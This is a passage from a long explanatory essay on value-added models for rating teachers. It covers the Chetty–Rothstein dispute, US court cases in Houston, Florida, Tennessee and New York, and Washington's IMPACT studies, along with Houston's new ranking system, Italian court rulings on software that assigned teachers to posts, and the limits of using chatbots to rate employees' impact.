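Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, they argued that Rothstein's check on earlier scores would fail even if their method were sound. A teacher's estimate comes from past test scores, so if the teacher has taught some of the same children before, one lucky year can raise both the estimate and the children's earlier scores. Chetty and his colleagues reproduced Rothstein's finding in simulated data where staff changes were random. In the New York data, the connection between estimates and earlier scores fell from 0.171 to a statistically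 insignificant 0.052 when they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before. They also argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing estimates creates its own bias, and that schools with no missing data show no forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles.

Rothstein answered part of this. He found a similar connection when he used only pupils' background, such as race and whether they received free lunches, which a lucky test year can't change. Chetty and colleagues replied that the equivalent check in New York, using facts such as parents' income, had found no such connection. A separate team repeated the work in Los Angeles and agreed with Chetty and colleagues.

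The two camps also disagree about the claim behind Chetty's testimony on lost earnings, that good teachers improve pupils' later lives. Rothstein had no earnings data, so he looked at school-leaving results and plans for college. Once he adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, none of his estimates based on staff changes differed clearly from zero. Chetty's camp replied that those adjustments are invalid and that Rothstein's sample was too small to rule out effects even larger than those found in New York.

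Neither side changed its position, but they differ little on how accurate the forecasts are. Chetty and colleagues report that the estimates of λ in the dispute range from 86 to 95.7 per cent, so all sides accept that most of the predicted difference between teachers is real. Chetty and colleagues think the choice between these figures hardly matters for policy. They have a good case if the question is whether pupils would gain on average from a policy that used these estimates.

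A model that predicts well for teachers as a group can still be wrong about the individual teacher who might lose her job. It can underrate everyone who takes the difficult classes and overrate everyone who gets the easy ones. Economists call an error that stays with a particular teacher "teacher-level bias". If these errors are unrelated to how good the teachers are, λ equals V(μ) / [V(μ) + V(b)], where V(μ) is the variance of teachers' real impacts and V(b) is the variance of the bias. A λ of 0.85 then means that the variance of the bias is about 18 per cent of the variance of real impacts.

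Rothstein calculated how this would affect a list of the bottom tenth of teachers. Even with unlimited data, which would remove the effect of luck, more than a quarter of the teachers on the list would not belong there. If better teachers tend to have estimates biased downwards, as some other research suggests, more than a third would not belong. With three years of ordinary data, luck and bias together would mean that nearly half were wrongly listed.

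Chetty and colleagues objected that those numbers depend on Rothstein's assumptions. But they agreed that teacher-level bias is what matters for misclassifying individuals, and that their study was not designed to measure it. They wrote that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests, and called for new experiments to estimate it directly.

Both camps later appeared in the Houston lawsuit. The school district hired John Friedman, one of Chetty's co-authors, as an expert witness in December 2015, as the reply discloses. The teachers' expert was Rothstein, who made the point about −2.01 and −1.99. Rothstein agreed under oath that there was pretty good evidence that a Houston teacher's score is correlated with her real effect on test results, so he was not arguing that the scores were meaningless. A score can contain real information about teachers in general and still be too unreliable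 to justify ending one person's career.

The models in the academic dispute were also better than most. Rothstein notes that school districts generally account for fewer facts about pupils than Chetty and colleagues did. The difference may not matter much, because in New York a model that used only each pupil's own earlier scores had a forecast bias of about 5 per cent, also indistinguishable from zero.

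### What the statisticians advised

The *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) has been cited by both supporters and critics of the models in support of their positions. The American Statistical Association declined to promote or condemn any specific use of them. It warned that the models typically measure correlation rather than causation, so an effect credited to a teacher may come from class size or private tutoring. It added that the standard errors are large even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable, and that scores can change substantially when a district switches to a different test or model.

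The statement's most quoted finding is that teachers account for between 1 and 14 per cent of the variation in pupils' test scores. The statement explicitly says this does not mean that teachers hardly matter, though critics often read it that way. Pupils differ so much from each other that even a valuable teacher explains little of the total variation. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises maths scores by about 0.14 standard deviations, which corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the variation. The low percentage does show that the measurement is hard, because the model has to find a small effect among much larger differences that have nothing to do with the teacher.

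The statement also describes studies in which schools randomly assigned classes to teachers. A teacher's earlier score predicted how much the new pupils would learn, but the correlations were generally below 0.5. Little depended on the scores in these studies, and the association cautioned that the results might not hold once teachers' jobs depended on the scores.

In *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014), SAS welcomed the statement, denied that the statisticians had "slammed" value-added models, and wrote that its own models largely adopt their recommendations. One recommendation was that estimates should always come with measures of their precision and a discussion of the model's assumptions and limits. Houston's index combines the estimate and its standard error into a single number, then converts that number into one of five labels. Someone who sees only "well below"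 can't tell whether the shortfall is large but uncertain or small but well measured.

The American Educational Research Association's *AERA Issues Statement on the Use of Value-Added Models* cautioned against using the models for high-stakes decisions about educators.

### What a language model supplies

An official can now get a figure for an employee's impact by pasting a list of her achievements into a chatbot and asking for a rating from 1 to 10. The list might show that she settled 900 benefit claims last year, but not how many the office would have settled if her post had been empty or if the next person on the hiring list had held it. A value-added model estimates the equivalent figure for a teacher, well or badly, from the results of thousands of other pupils. The chatbot has only the employee's list and whatever it learned in training about similar jobs. If the official tells it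 to consider the counterfactual, it will probably write a more thoughtful paragraph, but it still won't have the data needed to estimate the missing figure.

The rating is therefore closer to a prediction of what a reader would think of the list. It may partly reflect impact, because people who achieve a lot often have more to write down. But people who describe ordinary work impressively will also get higher ratings, and the rating will not capture the contribution of an employee who mainly helps her colleagues make fewer mistakes.

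A language model's answer also depends on the exact text it receives. It may well give different numbers for "rate this person's impact" and "how much worse off would we be without her?", though most officials would think these were the same question. The number may also change if the files are in a different order, or if the same question is asked again. An agency can measure this instability by asking about the same people in many different ways and recording how much the ratings vary.

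That variation measures only how consistent the model is, so it shouldn't be treated as the standard error of an impact estimate. Suppose an agency asks about one employee in 25 different wordings, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average rating then has a standard error of 0.2 points. This measures how close the average is to the rating the agency would get from endless rewordings, not how close it is to her impact. If she writes plainly and the model underrates people who do, it will underrate her in all 25 versions. As with the teacher who always gets the difficult pupils, repetition makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

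A language model also has no built-in equivalent of shrinkage. When a value-added model has data from only one small class, it moves the estimate towards the average by a known amount. A language model may give a 3 or a 9 as readily from a two-line description as from a full file, and the number doesn't show how little information it was based on.

Language models can still help estimate impact. A current model can write and run the code for a value-added analysis. The estimate then comes from the data and has a proper standard error, but it still has all the problems described above. A model could also turn classroom observations or principals' comments into an extra input. Chetty and colleagues note that information beyond test scores, such as principals' ratings, might improve forecasts of how well a teacher will do.

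An agency could test whether a chatbot's own ratings are any good. Chetty and colleagues suggest that their method of following staff changes could check personnel ratings in other professions. For teachers, an agency would collect the chatbot's ratings first, wait for people to change schools, and see whether pupils' results moved as the ratings implied. This would measure forecast bias, but still not the error in any one person's rating. For a policy adviser or a grants officer, there is usually no yearly test result to compare with the rating, so the agency could not run this check.

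## What happened when teachers' jobs depended on value-added scores?

Houston's lawyers told a federal district court in Texas that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of pupils' performance to evaluate teachers. In most places, very few teachers seem to have lost their jobs because of the new evaluations. Houston and Washington, DC, were exceptions. Houston's teachers persuaded a judge that they had no fair way to contest their scores. The best evidence that a strict system can improve teaching comes from Washington, although value-added scores were only one part of its system.

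### Houston's campaign to remove low scorers

Houston introduced new teacher appraisals in 2011–12. Supervisors rated teachers on instructional practice and professional expectations. The appraisals also counted pupils' performance, which the district measured with SAS's value-added model wherever suitable tests existed. This component made up 50 per cent of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2014–15 the district reduced it to 30 per cent, with 50 per cent for instructional practice and 20 per cent for professional expectations.

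These weights may understate how much the scores mattered. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom practice with the value-added scores. If so, a low score would also have lowered a teacher's classroom rating. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open.

In 2012 the district added "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" as a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also cited this as good cause for ending contracts with no end date. That year it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of ineffective teachers. The share of ineffective teachers who left was 20.3 per cent in 2011–12, 24.4 per cent in 2012–13 and 25.0 per cent in 2013–14.

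The district fell far short of its goal of having 85 per cent of low-scoring teachers leave. The Houston opinion doesn't give the departure rate for other teachers, so it is impossible to tell how many of the low scorers would have left anyway.

Few of these departures involved a formal dismissal. The union's president, Zeph Capo, identified from district documents 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had acted to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another job before any termination hearing. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers in 2012 and 2013, after proposing to end their contracts for poor performance and a lack of pupil progress. Because people left before a hearing, there were few occasions when anyone had to prove that a score was right.

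### Scores that nobody could check

The district didn't audit the scores it received from SAS or pay anyone else to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching that it attributed to them. This wasn't enough information to reproduce a score. Even Rothstein, who had far more access to the underlying code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce one.

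The district accepted that scores could contain mistakes, but it would not promptly correct one that someone found. It explained in its FAQ that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for the analysis again, and every other teacher's report could change.

Correcting one teacher's data can change everyone's scores because the model compares teachers with each other. Suppose ten teachers' classes improve by an average of 50 points, and the district discovers that one class improved by 10 points more than it had recorded. The average rises to 51, so the other nine teachers each drop one point relative to the average, although their own classes' results haven't changed. With thousands of teachers the shift would usually be tiny, but Houston calculated scores to two decimal places, so it could still move someone across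 a cut-off. The Houston court called this "house-of-cards fragility". To be sure that her own score was correct, a teacher would have needed to check everyone else's data too.

### Why the procedural claim survived

The union and a group of teachers sued in May 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, available when the important facts are not in dispute. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith, who heard the case with both sides' consent, ruled in May 2017.

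Smith first found that most of the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs. The district argued that they also had to show an actual loss, not just a plan that might cause one. Smith replied that this might be true of a claim for damages, but the teachers wanted an order to stop the practice, which required only a realistic threat of loss. He found that threat in the district's targets and termination letters.

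He then had to decide whether the district's procedures gave teachers a fair chance to defend themselves. Texas law let a teacher facing termination have a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present her own case to a hearing examiner. The teachers argued that these rights didn't help when the main evidence was a number that nobody could examine.

Smith agreed, relying on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a case about drug tests. In that case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, overturned the dismissal of two air traffic controllers. They had given urine samples in 1980 after a supervisor suspected them of using drugs, and a private laboratory reported traces of cocaine. By the time their lawyer asked for the samples to have them tested independently, the laboratory had disposed of them with the agency's permission.

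The aviation agency said the controllers could still question the laboratory's director and criticise its general methods. The Fifth Circuit did not think this could replace a second test, since the director would obviously defend his own results. It held that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves. It also barred the agency from using the laboratory's results, which left no credible evidence against the two men.

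Houston's teachers were in much the same position. They knew roughly how the method worked but could not repeat the calculation that counted against them. Smith thought their argument was stronger than the controllers' in one respect. A urine test is a routine way to detect a physical substance, while the district admitted that academics were still arguing about whether value-added models measure good teaching.

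In one of its three replies, the district said that the Constitution did not require that teachers be able to replicate scores "down to the last decimal point". Smith answered that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

It also argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by forcing the company to reveal its trade secrets. Smith accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but he wrote that a public agency could not use the secret calculations to make decisions about people's jobs if doing so denied them due process. The remedy was to end the policy, which would leave the company's software confidential.

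The district's best reply was that the laboratory results were the only real evidence in *Banks*, while the score was only one factor in Houston. Smith rejected this because of the district's removal goal. Since this part of the ruling depends heavily on Houston's conduct, a district with no removal goal that told its hearing officers to look for other evidence of poor teaching would have had a better chance of distinguishing its case from *Banks*.

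Smith let the procedural claim go to trial, but the two sides settled before it began. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate any teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

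Capo said that in practice this ended the use of value-added scores for dismissals in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The promise would still allow dismissals based on a score that teachers could check. No appeals court ruled on the case, so other courts can disagree with Smith.

### Measures that were unfair but lawful

Smith dismissed the teachers' three other claims. The teachers had argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of finding effective teachers, because they were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, varied widely from year to year and often conflicted with other evidence of good teaching. But a government policy passes the constitutional test of rationality if it has even a debatable connection to a legitimate aim. Rothstein had conceded that the scores contained real information, which made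 it very hard to call them irrational.

The second claim was that the system was too vague, because teachers couldn't tell how to raise their scores. Smith found the rule clear enough, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low value-added score, though a clear rule can still be unfair or prone to error. The third claim was that teachers were treated unequally through the alleged practice of matching supervisors' ratings to the scores. An equal protection claim requires that people be sorted into groups, and Smith could not see how this practice did that.

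Other courts had already given governments a lot of freedom to choose measures. In *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), better known as *Cook v. Bennett*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered a Florida law that based at least half of a teacher's evaluation on pupils' progress in state tests. The state had built its value-added model for teachers of English and maths. Most school districts couldn't afford to develop tests for other subjects, so they used the English and maths results for everyone.

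An art teacher could be rated on how her pupils did in maths. Teachers whose pupils took no suitable tests were rated on results from the whole school, including those of children they had never taught. These ratings were part of evaluations that affected teachers' eligibility for pay rises. All the teachers who sued had done substantially worse on the ratings than on the rest of their evaluations.

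The Eleventh Circuit upheld the scheme, although it wrote that the scheme had "without a doubt" produced some unfair results. Officials could reasonably believe that a good art teacher helps pupils in their other lessons or improves the whole school, and that shared scores would encourage teachers to try to improve it. The state didn't have to produce evidence for either belief.

This tolerance has a limit. The Florida teachers cited a 1972 case in which a court stopped a Mississippi school district from requiring its teachers to reach a minimum score on a graduate school entrance exam. Nobody disputed that the exam could not predict how well someone would teach. The value-added model was different because the Florida teachers' own lawyers conceded that it could measure some small part of a teacher's effect.

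Tennessee teachers raised a similar complaint in *Wagner v. Haslam*, a 2015 case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. They pointed out that an excellent art teacher would get the same school-wide score as a poor computing teacher at the same school. The judge dismissed the claims against nearly all the defendants. According to the Houston opinion, she gave examples of measures that really would be irrational, such as whether the Nashville Sounds baseball team had a winning season.

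In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), another Tennessee case, science teacher Mark Taylor objected to a value-added score based on only 22 of his 142 pupils. The rest were in an advanced course that the state test didn't cover. He received the lowest possible score and no bonus, although his classroom observations had gone well. When he complained, officials told him that his concern did not count as a grievance. The state let teachers challenge whether the data had been attributed to the right teacher, but not whether the data covered enough pupils to judge them fairly.

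William Sanders, who had developed Tennessee's model, was asked whether such a small fraction of a teacher's pupils was a proper basis for judging the teacher's overall effectiveness, and he answered, "of course not". The judge found this criticism compelling but ruled against Taylor, according to Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016). The judge described the court's role as "extremely limited" and held that Taylor had no protected interest in a bonus.

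Part of the judge's reasoning rested on a statistical error. Tennessee rated teachers "approaching average" if their scores were one standard error below the expected level, which the parties described as 68 per cent confidence that their pupils had made less progress than average. The judge said 68 per cent must be rational because civil courts decide cases on a 51 per cent probability. A confidence level describes how often a method captures the true value over many uses, not the probability that a particular teacher is below average.

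That probability could be higher. Chetty and colleagues found a reliability of 0.43 for scores based on one year of maths results. If the scores are that reliable, and teachers' real impacts and the errors both follow bell curves, a teacher exactly one standard error below average has about a 74 per cent chance of truly being below average. The judge's conclusion therefore still holds despite his mistake. However, half of all teachers are below average, so even strong evidence that a teacher is one of them doesn't show that they teach badly.

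In all three cases, the main argument was that the government had chosen a bad measure, and courts were unwilling to second-guess that choice. Houston's teachers had more success when they argued that they could not check whether the district had applied its measure correctly.

### A single score overturned in New York

One teacher did get a court to reject her score as unreasonable. Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City. In 2012–13 the state gave her 14 out of 20 for her pupils' growth and rated her "effective". The next year it gave her 1 out of 20 and rated her "ineffective", though her pupils' results had hardly changed. About 61 per cent of them met the state standard in English and 72 per cent in maths, compared with a state average of about 31 per cent. She had no right to an administrative appeal, so she went to court.

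New York used a method slightly different from value-added modelling (Education Week, 2016). It gave each pupil a percentile rank by comparing their progress with that of similar pupils. In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), the New York Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court, heard two main criticisms of the method.

The first criticism was that strong pupils had no room to improve. One child scored at the very top in third-grade maths. The model predicted an even higher score in fourth grade, but the child got two of the 66 questions wrong, and Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for that pupil's growth. The second criticism was that the state had decided in advance how many teachers would fail. Each year it would rate 7 per cent of them "ineffective", even if every child in New York did better than before.

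The state's experts had a reasonable answer to the first criticism. They said Lederman was confusing high achievement with growth, and that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. They also looked at the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier results were most like those of her pupils. Of these teachers, 85 were rated effective or highly effective and only 3 ineffective, so having a strong class did not guarantee a bad score. The experts said less about why her own score had collapsed in a single year. Rothstein, who gave evidence in this case too, said he knew of no research showing that scores based on one year were reliable.

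The judge found the score arbitrary and threw it out. He cited "convincing and detailed evidence of bias", including the effects of small classes and high-performing pupils, according to New York State United Teachers' *Union to continue fight for meaningful evaluation system* (2016). He did not rule on the method as a whole, because the state had already suspended its use in evaluations for four years.

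Lederman had an easier legal test to meet than the teachers in Florida and Tennessee. Under New York's administrative law, she had to show only that the state had reached this particular result without a sound basis in reason or the facts, not that no sensible official could have adopted the policy. Her principal and superintendent also supported her, and both called her pupils' results evidence of "extraordinarily effective teaching". She had kept her job throughout, so the case doesn't show what a court would have done about a dismissal.

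### Washington's dismissals and bonuses

None of these lawsuits tested whether pupils benefit when a district removes teachers with low scores. The best evidence on that comes from Washington, DC, where the public schools introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009–10.

IMPACT gave every teacher between 100 and 400 points. The district dismissed teachers with fewer than 175 at the end of the year. Those with 175 to 249 were rated "minimally effective", and the district dismissed them if they got the same rating the next year. Teachers with 350 or more were "highly effective" and could earn a bonus of up to $25,000. A second such rating in a row could also bring a large permanent pay rise. The district dismissed 165 teachers for poor ratings in 2010 and 206 in 2011.

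Value-added scores initially made up half of the IMPACT score for teachers of English and maths in the tested grades, but fewer than one in five teachers were in this group. For most of the others, the largest share came from classroom observations by principals and by experienced teachers from outside the school. IMPACT therefore provides evidence about a system of strict consequences, and only partly about value-added scores.

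The economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff studied its effects in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015). They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teachers who scored just under 250 points with those who scored just over it. A teacher with 249 points is probably about as good as one with 251, but only the first faces dismissal the following year. If the two groups then behave differently, the threat is the likely cause.

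The first year's ratings had no clear effect, perhaps because teachers doubted that the system would last. After the second year's ratings, the threat of dismissal raised the share of teachers who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. Teachers just above the "highly effective" cut-off, who stood to gain a permanent pay rise, improved by 0.24 standard deviations.

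This is strong evidence that the consequences changed what teachers did. But it applies only to teachers near the two cut-offs, and Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement with the same IMPACT scores that determined the consequences. Some teachers might have raised their scores by learning what observers wanted to see, without teaching any better.

*Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), a later study by Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues, looked instead at how pupils' test results changed when teachers left and the district replaced them. When a low-rated teacher left, pupils' scores rose by about 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. Across all departures, including those of good teachers, the gain in maths was 0.08.

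The 0.21 effect is large. Chetty and colleagues put the effect of one standard deviation of teacher quality at 0.14, which would make Washington's replacements about one and a half standard deviations better than the low-rated teachers who left. A district that struggles to fill its posts could not expect the same result.

The effects also seem to have lasted. In *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (2021), Dee, Jessalynn James and Wyckoff studied IMPACT after the district had raised its standards for weaker teachers and reduced the weight of value-added scores. The threat of dismissal still led some low-rated teachers to leave and others to improve, so the system evidently could work without giving test scores half the weight.

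Washington also had the kind of calculation error that Houston's teachers feared. In December 2013 the school district disclosed that a mistake by its contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, had led to wrong evaluations the previous school year for 44 teachers, nearly a tenth of those with value-added scores. About half of the ratings were too high and half too low. The district had dismissed one teacher because of the mistake and said it would reinstate that teacher. A dismissed teacher without access to the calculations would have had little chance of discovering the error alone.

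### Why the national reforms had no measurable effect

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, overhauled their teacher evaluation systems, many of them to win federal money. Joshua Bleiberg, Eric Brunner and colleagues estimated the reforms' combined effect in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023). Because states made the change in different years, the researchers could compare pupils' results in states that had already reformed with those in states that had not yet.

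On average, they found no effect on test scores, school graduation or college enrolment. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average gain in test scores as small as 0.015 standard deviations. They also found little evidence that states with stricter systems did better, which counts against the idea that the reforms failed only because most states' designs were too weak.

The Washington and national results are compatible because they measure different things. The Washington studies estimated what happened to teachers near a cut-off and to pupils whose teachers left. Bleiberg and colleagues estimated the average effect for all pupils, most of whom had teachers who were never at risk. If a state replaced 1 per cent of its teachers each year and got the full Washington gain of 0.21 in their classes, its average maths score would rise by only about 0.002. It would need to replace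 about 7 per cent to reach 0.015 within a year.

Few states are likely to have come close to that. Kraft and Gilmour found that managers mostly kept giving high ratings after the reforms. When strict laws are applied leniently, a study that compares states' laws will find little difference between strict states and lenient ones. Washington, D.C., probably stands out mainly because its school district actually dismissed teachers and paid large bonuses.

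Bleiberg and colleagues suggest several further reasons. Unions and parents opposed the reforms in many places, and thousands of school districts had to carry them out, often without enough trained observers. Most states also made teaching less secure without raising pay, which may have deterred good candidates. Results from a few unusual cities may not apply elsewhere. Washington has a single citywide school district and could attract replacements with high salaries, but a rural district that dismisses its only physics teacher may not find another.

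### Houston's ranking system in 2025 and 2026

Houston's schools are again attaching serious consequences to teachers' scores. In June 2023 Texas took control of the district and appointed a new superintendent, Mike Miles, and a new board. Two months later the board approved an evaluation system that graded teachers along a bell curve. The union sued, saying the district had not consulted teachers as state law required, according to Houston Landing, a local news site. A judge temporarily blocked the system the next day, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the works for state's teacher evaluation system*. The district then switched to the state's standard evaluation method, Houston Public Media reported.

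The board tried again in March 2025 and voted 8–0 for a revised version, the Teacher Excellence System. It covers about 11,000 teachers, according to Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan*. Under Houston ISD's *TES Guidebook* (2025), classroom observations count for 45 per cent of a teacher's evaluation, pupils' results for 35, planning and professionalism for 15, and the school's overall performance for 5.

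The district no longer uses a secret formula for pupils' results. For most maths and reading teachers, it calculates the percentage of their pupils who reached a growth target in each half of the year and the percentage who finished above a national benchmark. It then ranks the teachers on each measure and awards points from a published table. For growth in the second half of the year, a teacher at the 39th percentile gets 11 points, while teachers at the 40th and 91st percentiles both get 13.

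The table thus treats some almost identical teachers differently and groups together others who are very different. It also has no standard error or other allowance for luck, which even the old index had. Some of the measures don't estimate impact at all. In Advanced Placement courses (university-level classes for school pupils), the district ranks teachers by their pupils' exam results, without adjusting for what the pupils could do beforehand.

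After adding up the points, the district ranks teachers again and assigns each overall rating to a fixed share of them. The bottom 3 per cent are rated "unsatisfactory", and another 37 per cent fall into the two "progressing" grades. With 11,000 teachers, about 330 would be unsatisfactory and 4,400 in all would be below "proficient", however well they taught. New York's system also used a preset share, 7 per cent.

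The district argues that fixed shares make the system fair across subjects, because a common pass mark would favour teachers whose subjects have easier tests. Miles has also said that ratings would become inflated without fixed shares. The first argument has some merit, but it assumes that every subject has the same proportion of good teachers. Ranking also brings back a problem from the old lawsuit, because a teacher still can't confirm her percentile without seeing her colleagues' results, even though the arithmetic is now public.

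From 2026–27, the rating determines returning teachers' pay, which ranges from $70,000 to $101,000, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. The district will base the first salaries on a single year's ratings and later ones on a two-year average. It also promises temporary protection for teachers whose ratings fall. The explanation lists the weight of pupils' results as 30 per cent instead of 35, but its listed weights add up to only 95 per cent.

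Tying pay to scores may be legally safer than tying dismissal to them, given the Tennessee ruling on bonuses and the Houston settlement, which the AFT describes as covering only dismissals. But a salary is more central to a job than a bonus, so a Texas court might treat the two differently.

Low ratings can still lead people to leave. Community Impact's *Houston ISD superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high-performing teachers* (2025) reports that the district says it kept 89 per cent of its top-rated teachers after 2024–25, when it still used the older evaluation system, and lost more of its lower-rated teachers. Miles says the pattern was similar in Dallas, where he helped create a comparable system as superintendent in the 2010s. But teachers with bad ratings have a reason to leave whether or not the ratings are accurate, so the pattern doesn't show that either district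 is losing its less effective teachers.

Even if pupils' results in Houston keep improving, it will be hard to tell how much the new ratings contributed, because the district has changed so much else at the same time. It has lengthened the school day at some schools, hired extra staff, and spent about $2,200 more per pupil at half of its schools, according to Dey and Reid (2026) in *Houston ISD's state takeover playbook is costing a fortune*. Other Texas districts are already copying Houston's approach.

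## What happened when software ranked or placed people in public posts?

In Houston, people still decided what to do about a low score, while Italy's education ministry let software assign teachers to posts directly. The ministry used it for new permanent staff in 2015, for transfers in 2016 and for substitute teachers from 2022. The software applied fixed rules to points and preferences, and did not estimate anyone's impact. But Italian judges had to decide what the state owes people when software assigns their posts, and much of their answer would also apply if the software used impact estimates.

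### Italy's 2015 hiring plan and 2016 transfers

Law 107 of 2015, known as the "good school" law, authorised the ministry to hire teachers permanently under an extraordinary national plan. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, describe the software that assigned the teachers as an expert system, a set of if/then rules that people write in advance. The ministry entered the regulations, the competition results and the list of vacancies, and the program produced the assignments. It did not learn from past data or predict anything.

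Under the law, each applicant ranked all of Italy's provinces by preference and chose between ordinary posts and posts supporting disabled pupils. The ministry then had to go through the provinces in that order and look in each for the applicant's preferred type of post.

Suppose Carla has 90 points, Dario has 70, and both want the only vacancy in Bari. The program should process Carla's application first and give her the post. If Dario gets Bari and Carla gets Milan, the ranking and the list of assignments are enough to give her good reason to suspect a mistake.

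Carla's experience was much like that of the teachers in *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), a ruling by the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court. They were upper secondary teachers on the Bari rankings, and in September 2015 the ministry offered them permanent jobs in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the same plan, colleagues with fewer points got permanent posts in their own subject and home province.

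A program can produce this result without any coding error. The plan filled one set of vacancies in phase B and another in phase C. If phase B had no suitable posts near Bari, the program would send a high-ranking teacher far away, and a lower-ranking one could then take a local post in phase C. The Consiglio di Stato treated the two phases as a single procedure because teachers had applied once for both, so the order of the phases was a weak justification for the result.

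The 2016 transfers led to similar complaints. The teachers in Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) had been through phase C and then taken part in a national transfer round. The program moved them to provinces further from home than the ones they had asked for, although several posts were open in the provinces they preferred.

### What the engineers found in the code

Gilda, a teachers' union, asked to see the transfer algorithm. The ministry refused in September 2016, and the union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome. The ministry had provided a memo that explained the program's logical steps in ordinary Italian. In 2017 the court ruled that the memo was not enough and that the union was entitled to the source code, according to Marongiu's *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment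 Relationships* (2023).

The union then commissioned a review by computing experts from two universities in Rome. According to the union's account, published by the local news site Molise Tabloid, the code for one phase of the transfers was in COBOL, a decades-old language, and the code for the other three was in C. The experts called the code bloated and redundant for such a simple task, and found that some lines were missing. The ministry had not handed over documentation of the database that held the program's inputs and results. The experts couldn't tell whether the ministry or its contractor had run the data through the program.

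The experts argued that a long program for a simple job is more likely to contain mistakes. That is a reason for suspicion, but badly written code can still give correct results. The union had also just fought the ministry in court over access to the code, so it was not a neutral client. The experts' most important finding was probably that the missing material made a complete check impossible. Without it, no outsider could rerun the transfers and show which teachers the program had sent to the wrong place, or why.

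This uncertainty arose over one of the easiest kinds of decision to automate. The points, preferences and vacancies were all on record, and the law described the correct procedure. There is no such correct answer to check an impact estimate against. A ministry that can't show that its software followed a simple rule will find it much harder to show that an estimate of a person's impact is right.

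### Why the assignments were unlawful

The Consiglio di Stato ruled on the 2015 hiring in April 2019 and on the 2016 transfers that December. It sided with the teachers both times, but in the April ruling it also wrote that public bodies should be encouraged to let software make the final decision in standardised procedures with many applications, objective data and no room for discretion. It reasoned that software saves time on repetitive work and prevents careless or dishonest officials from interfering.

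Under the same ruling, an official could not hand discretion over to software. The administration had to use its discretion when it designed the program, and the program's rule had to give a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely.

In December the Consiglio di Stato went further. It saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, and thought they could help especially where the discretion is technical. This part of the case law matters most for impact estimates, since judging how much someone contributes requires discretion. But the transfers depended on objective criteria, so the court didn't have to work out what its view would mean for a decision about merit.

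It set three conditions, which it drew largely from European data-protection law:

- People must be able to know that an automated process is deciding about them, and to understand its logic.
- A human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate, and the administration must correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low.

The second condition fits awkwardly with the court's praise for software that leads directly to the final decision. The court requires a person with the power to reject a result, but doesn't say how many results that person has to look at.

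The court decided the case on the first condition. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply its directives translated into mathematics. The Consiglio di Stato replied that the ministry had merely assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful, and had to prove it, at least by explaining what instructions the program had received and how it had carried them out.

A teacher near the top of a ranking can legitimately expect to be placed before those below her. If she isn't, the state owes her a reason, and here nobody could give one. A court must also be able to check whether the decision is lawful. The April ruling said that, for an automated decision, this includes checking how the program was built, what data went in, whether the data were valid and whether the rule itself was reasonable. If neither the teacher nor the court can check these things, her right to challenge the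 decision gives her little protection.

For this reason the court held that it was a defect in itself that no one could understand how the program had assigned the posts, so the teachers did not have to find the bug. In the hiring case, the court also had evidence that particular results broke the law. For example, the ministry had sent teachers with years of service hundreds of kilometres away while less experienced colleagues got the places they wanted. In the transfer case, the teachers won even though, by the court's own account, they were objecting to the method as a whole.

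### Secrecy and the supplier

The ministry could not rely on its software supplier's confidentiality either. The Consiglio di Stato held that companies that supply tools for exercising public authority accept the transparency that comes with it. The administration had to be able to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and which data counted as relevant. It also had to translate the technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could read.

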